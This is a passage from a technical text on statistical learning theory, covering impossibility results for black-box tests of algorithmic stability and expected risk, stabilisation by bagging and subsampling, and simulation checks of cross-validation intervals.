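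The simplest such test divides n labelled observations into n/t separate training sets of size t. On each set, the analyst fits the learner with and without one observation and compares the two predictions for a new case. If δ is 0.1, an unstable learner passes each comparison with probability below 0.9, so it passes 29 in a row less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). With t = 100, the analyst needs 2,900 labelled observations to certify even a perfectly stable learner.

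This seems wasteful, but Kim and Barber prove that no cleverer test can do much better. If δ* is the true probability of a large change and the features and outcomes can take a continuum of values, the probability of correctly certifying a stable learner is at most

α × ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^(n/t)

In ten-fold cross-validation n/t is 1.11, so with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 a perfectly stable learner passes the test at most 5.6% of the time. A test that ignored the data and certified learners at random 5% of the time would have almost as much power.

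The proof compares the learner with a modified copy that behaves the same way unless its training data contain one particular outcome value, which makes its predictions erratic. Suppose slightly more than 10% of training sets of size t contain this value. The copy is then unstable, so a valid test certifies it as stable at most 5% of the time. But about 89% of samples of size n do not contain the value, and in those samples every experiment gives the same result for both learners. Trying invented outcomes doesn't solve this, because there are infinitely many and the test will miss some. The original learner is therefore certified at most 5%/0.89 = 5.6% of the time. Kim and Barber show that a test gains little from knowing that the learner returns only linear models, or from inspecting their coefficients, because the modification is in the fitting procedure.

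Limit theorems for cross-validation require much stronger stability than δ = 0.1. A classifier meets their loss-stability condition if the probability that one training observation changes a prediction is of smaller order than 1/t. Certifying even δ = 1/t with the simple test takes about 3t comparisons, or 3t² observations. For t = 100 that is 30,000 observations, and a data set of 100,000 is large enough only for t up to about 180.

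### Finite data and finite computing time

Kim and Barber's bound does not apply when the features and the outcome can take only finitely many values, because an analyst with unlimited time could then try every possible training set. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) covers this case by limiting B, the total number of observations the test may feed to the learner across all fits.

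Several limits then apply at once to the probability of certifying a stable learner. One has the same form as before, with B/t as the exponent. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, ten fits at size t therefore allow a probability of at most 14%, however much data the analyst has. This limit exists because a learner with random starting values might fail only for a few random seeds, which the test may not have tried. The other limits depend on n/t and disappear only when B is large enough to search through the possible outcomes and feature values.

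For example, suppose the outcome is yes or no and there are 20 yes/no features. The outcomes are easy to search, but the features have about a million combinations. With 100 observations and 1,000 fits at t = 100, the test certifies a perfectly stable learner at most 6.2% of the time. Luo and Barber conclude that with little data, exhaustive search is essentially the only generally valid way to certify stability.

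### Evaluating a learner without assuming stability

An analyst who cannot establish stability might try to test the learner's expected risk directly. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish this from evaluating a fitted model, which needs only a hold-out set. They consider tests of whether the expected risk R at training size t is below a threshold τ. Such a test must be valid for every learner and population, and there must be infinitely many possible data values. For a bounded loss, the probability of detecting a low risk is at most

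α × (1 + (τ − R) / (R_max − τ))^(n/t)

where R_max is the highest risk any model could have. This leaves out a small adjustment to τ that vanishes as n grows. If the loss is unbounded, the probability is never above α.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 observations with balanced labels and a learner that finds a perfect classifier. A model trained on 900 of them classifies the other 100 correctly, which would happen with probability below 10⁻³⁰ if its risk were 1/2. The fitted model is clearly excellent, but no assumption-free test at the 5% level has more than an 11% chance of showing that the models this learner produces from 900 observations are, on average, better than a coin toss.

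The gap again arises because a learner can be sabotaged to return the worst possible model whenever its training set contains a rare value. If half of all training sets of size 900 contain that value, the learner's expected risk is 1/2. But 46% of samples of 1,000 lack the value, and every model trained on data from those samples is perfect. With 1,000 observations and t = 900, the chance of showing that one learner has lower expected risk than another is also at most about 11%.

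Smaller training sets make the problem easier. With 1,000 observations, the analyst can form five separate training sets of 199, each with one test case. Five correct predictions are then enough to reject a risk of 1/2 at the 5% level. But the conclusion applies to a learner trained on 199 observations, which may be considerably worse than one trained on 900.

#### How much stability helps

Assuming stability removes the limit only if the stability is strong enough. Leave-one-out stability in the L₂ norm, β, is the root-mean-square change in loss when one training observation is removed. Luo and Barber show that the risk of a model fitted to t observations typically differs from the expected risk by at most √t × β. If β is of smaller order than 1/√t, fitted models typically have nearly the same risk, so a hold-out estimate for one of them also estimates the learner's expected risk.

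If the analyst can assume only that β is at most 2B/√t, where B is now the largest possible loss, the bound on the test is the same as with no stability assumption. The sabotaged learner satisfies this assumption because removing an observation matters only if it has the rare value, which has probability of about 0.7/t. The bound does not improve gradually as the assumed stability increases. In terms of S_ms, the threshold is of order 1/t, and the central limit theorems require S_ms to shrink faster than that.

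### Making a learner stable by averaging

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, fits a learner to many random subsamples of the training data and averages the predictions. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that this stabilises any learner whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, give the result in mean-square form. If each subsample contains a share p of the t training observations, then for every data set and every new case, the average squared change in the prediction when one observation is removed is at most

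p / (4(t − 1)(1 − p))

Removing an observation changes the average prediction by 1/(1 − p) times the covariance between whether a subsample includes that observation and what the model fitted to that subsample predicts. A prediction between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, and the inclusion of one observation is almost uncorrelated with the inclusion of another. The prediction therefore cannot be strongly correlated with the inclusion of many observations, so only a few of them can have a large effect.

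The normal limit around the fold-model risk requires t × S_loss to be negligible relative to σ_V², so the table shows the guarantee multiplied by t.

| Subsample size | t × guarantee, t = 900 | t × guarantee, t = 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of t | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Half of t | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| √t | 0.0086 | 0.00084 |

When each subsample is a fixed share of the data, the guarantee has order 1/t, which just misses the required rate. Soloff and colleagues also show that no general guarantee for such subsamples can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the share shrinks as t grows, the guarantee reaches the required rate for losses with bounded slope.

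The constants are still a problem. For squared error on outcomes between 0 and 1, S_loss can be up to 16 times the guarantee, because the slope of the loss is at most 2 and a swap amounts to two removals. If the outcomes are uniform and unrelated to the features, σ_V² is only about 0.0056. With subsamples of size √t, the guarantee then allows t × S_loss to be as large as 25 times σ_V² at t = 900 and 2.4 times at t = 90,000. The bagged learner may be far more stable than the theorem guarantees.

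The guarantee is also not enough to make the naive interval valid for the expected risk. Lei's condition for validity requires the mean-square change in a model's risk to be of smaller order than 1/t², but the guaranteed bound is never below about 1/(4t²) because p is at least 1/t.

The guarantee also covers only the averaged prediction, not a class label derived from it. For example, when the majority rule is trained on 100 coin-toss labels, removing one label reverses its prediction about 4% of the time, so the mean-square change is 0.04. Averaging the rule over random halves of the data turns the prediction into a share of votes and reduces the mean-square change to about 0.0009. But rounding this share to 0 or 1 gives back the original majority rule and its instability. Bagging therefore gives no such guarantee for an error rate.

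Soloff and colleagues tested bagging on logistic regression with almost no penalty, 500 observations and 200 features. Removing one observation often changed the prediction considerably, but averaging the predictions of models fitted to 10,000 random halves of the data kept the changes within the guaranteed limit. Bagging also stabilised regression trees of depth 50. With 1,000 observations, the logistic regression was stable without bagging, which made little difference. These results are only illustrations, since each setting used one data set and one new case.

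#### The price of averaging

The theorem applies to an average over all possible subsamples. Matching that average with random subsamples requires about as many of them as there are training observations, which Soloff and colleagues call typically unrealistic. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 observations would then take about 9,000 fits, nearly as many as the 11,000 that nested cross-validation needs.

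Small subsamples can also make the predictions worse, and the cross-validation estimate then describes the bagged learner, not the original one. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a learner that always returns the same prediction is perfectly stable. Chakraborty and colleagues study the best accuracy an estimator can have at a given level of stability. For the mean of bounded data, requiring stability for every observation reduces accuracy about as much as requiring it on average, but for heavy-tailed data the losses in accuracy differ substantially. Barber and Samworth leave open how much different kinds of averaging change a learner's predictions.

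*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the bagging guarantee to the removal of several observations at once, as when K-fold cross-validation leaves out a fold. *Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization* (2026) averages over noisy copies of the data instead of subsamples, and finds that more copies give more stability. Barber and Samworth's theory covers both subsampling and added noise, and shows that noise can protect against corrupted observations.

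### Simulating from a large data set

An analyst with a large data set from a similar population can also check an interval directly, much as O'Connell and Speiser checked their variance formula on simulated data. The procedure is:

1. Draw many separate samples of the size of interest.
2. Run cross-validation on each and record the estimate and its naive variance.
3. Measure the fold models' true risks on the records outside the sample.
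4. Compare the actual variance and coverage with the nominal ones.

A data set of 100,000 records can be split into 1,000 separate samples of 100. The measured variance of a roughly normal estimate then has a standard error of about 4.5% of its value, and the measured coverage of a 95% interval has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. These errors are small enough to detect most of the failures described so far. The analyst can also estimate S_loss directly by swapping one training observation and measuring the change in loss on thousands of other records.

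This check works only for samples much smaller than the large data set, and extrapolating to larger samples is risky. A value that occurs once in 100,000 records appears in 0.1% of training sets of 100 records but in 63% of training sets of 100,000. If it ruins the fitted model, checks on small samples will almost never detect the problem. Even without rare values, stability can get worse as the sample grows, as in the soft-thresholding comparison, where the relative instability r increased.

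An analyst without a large data set can draw bootstrap samples or simulate from an estimated population. Kim and Barber count both as black-box tests, so their bound applies to any certificate of stability obtained this way. Finding instability is much easier. If δ were 0.1, two independent training sets would both show a large change at most 1% of the time, so two such changes are strong evidence against stability. Certifying stability at the same δ takes 29 comparisons with no large change.

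### How far the negative results reach

These limits apply to tests that must be valid for every learner, including those built to fail on a secret value. Real learners are not built that way, and an analyst who knows that the learner is ridge regression with a fixed penalty can rely on a proof of stability instead of a test. Luo and Barber note that even when the population is unknown, estimating the expected risk is relatively straightforward for a simple learner such as nearest neighbours. The theorems therefore do not show that most learners are unstable or that most cross-validation intervals are wrong.

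But the worst case is not entirely artificial. In Bengio and Grandvalet's regression with outliers, a few extreme observations greatly increased the covariance between folds. If such observations are rare enough to be missing from the sample, neither the cross-validation estimate nor any test on the same data will detect the problem. Ruling out such observations requires outside knowledge, such as a known limit on the range of the measurements.

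Some purposes may also require only a weaker form of stability. Kim and Barber point out that prediction intervals based on leave-one-out errors only need the learner to be stable when one new observation is added to the data already in hand. This may be easier to test because the analyst can see all the other observations, but Kim and Barber leave the question open.

Luo and Barber suggest studying learners that are only partly black boxes, such as a complex model that builds features for a simple regression. If the complex model was trained on other data, its features are fixed and the learner is just the regression, so a proof for ridge regression applies. If it learns the features from the same observations, replacing one observation can also change the features, and the proof no longer covers the whole procedure.
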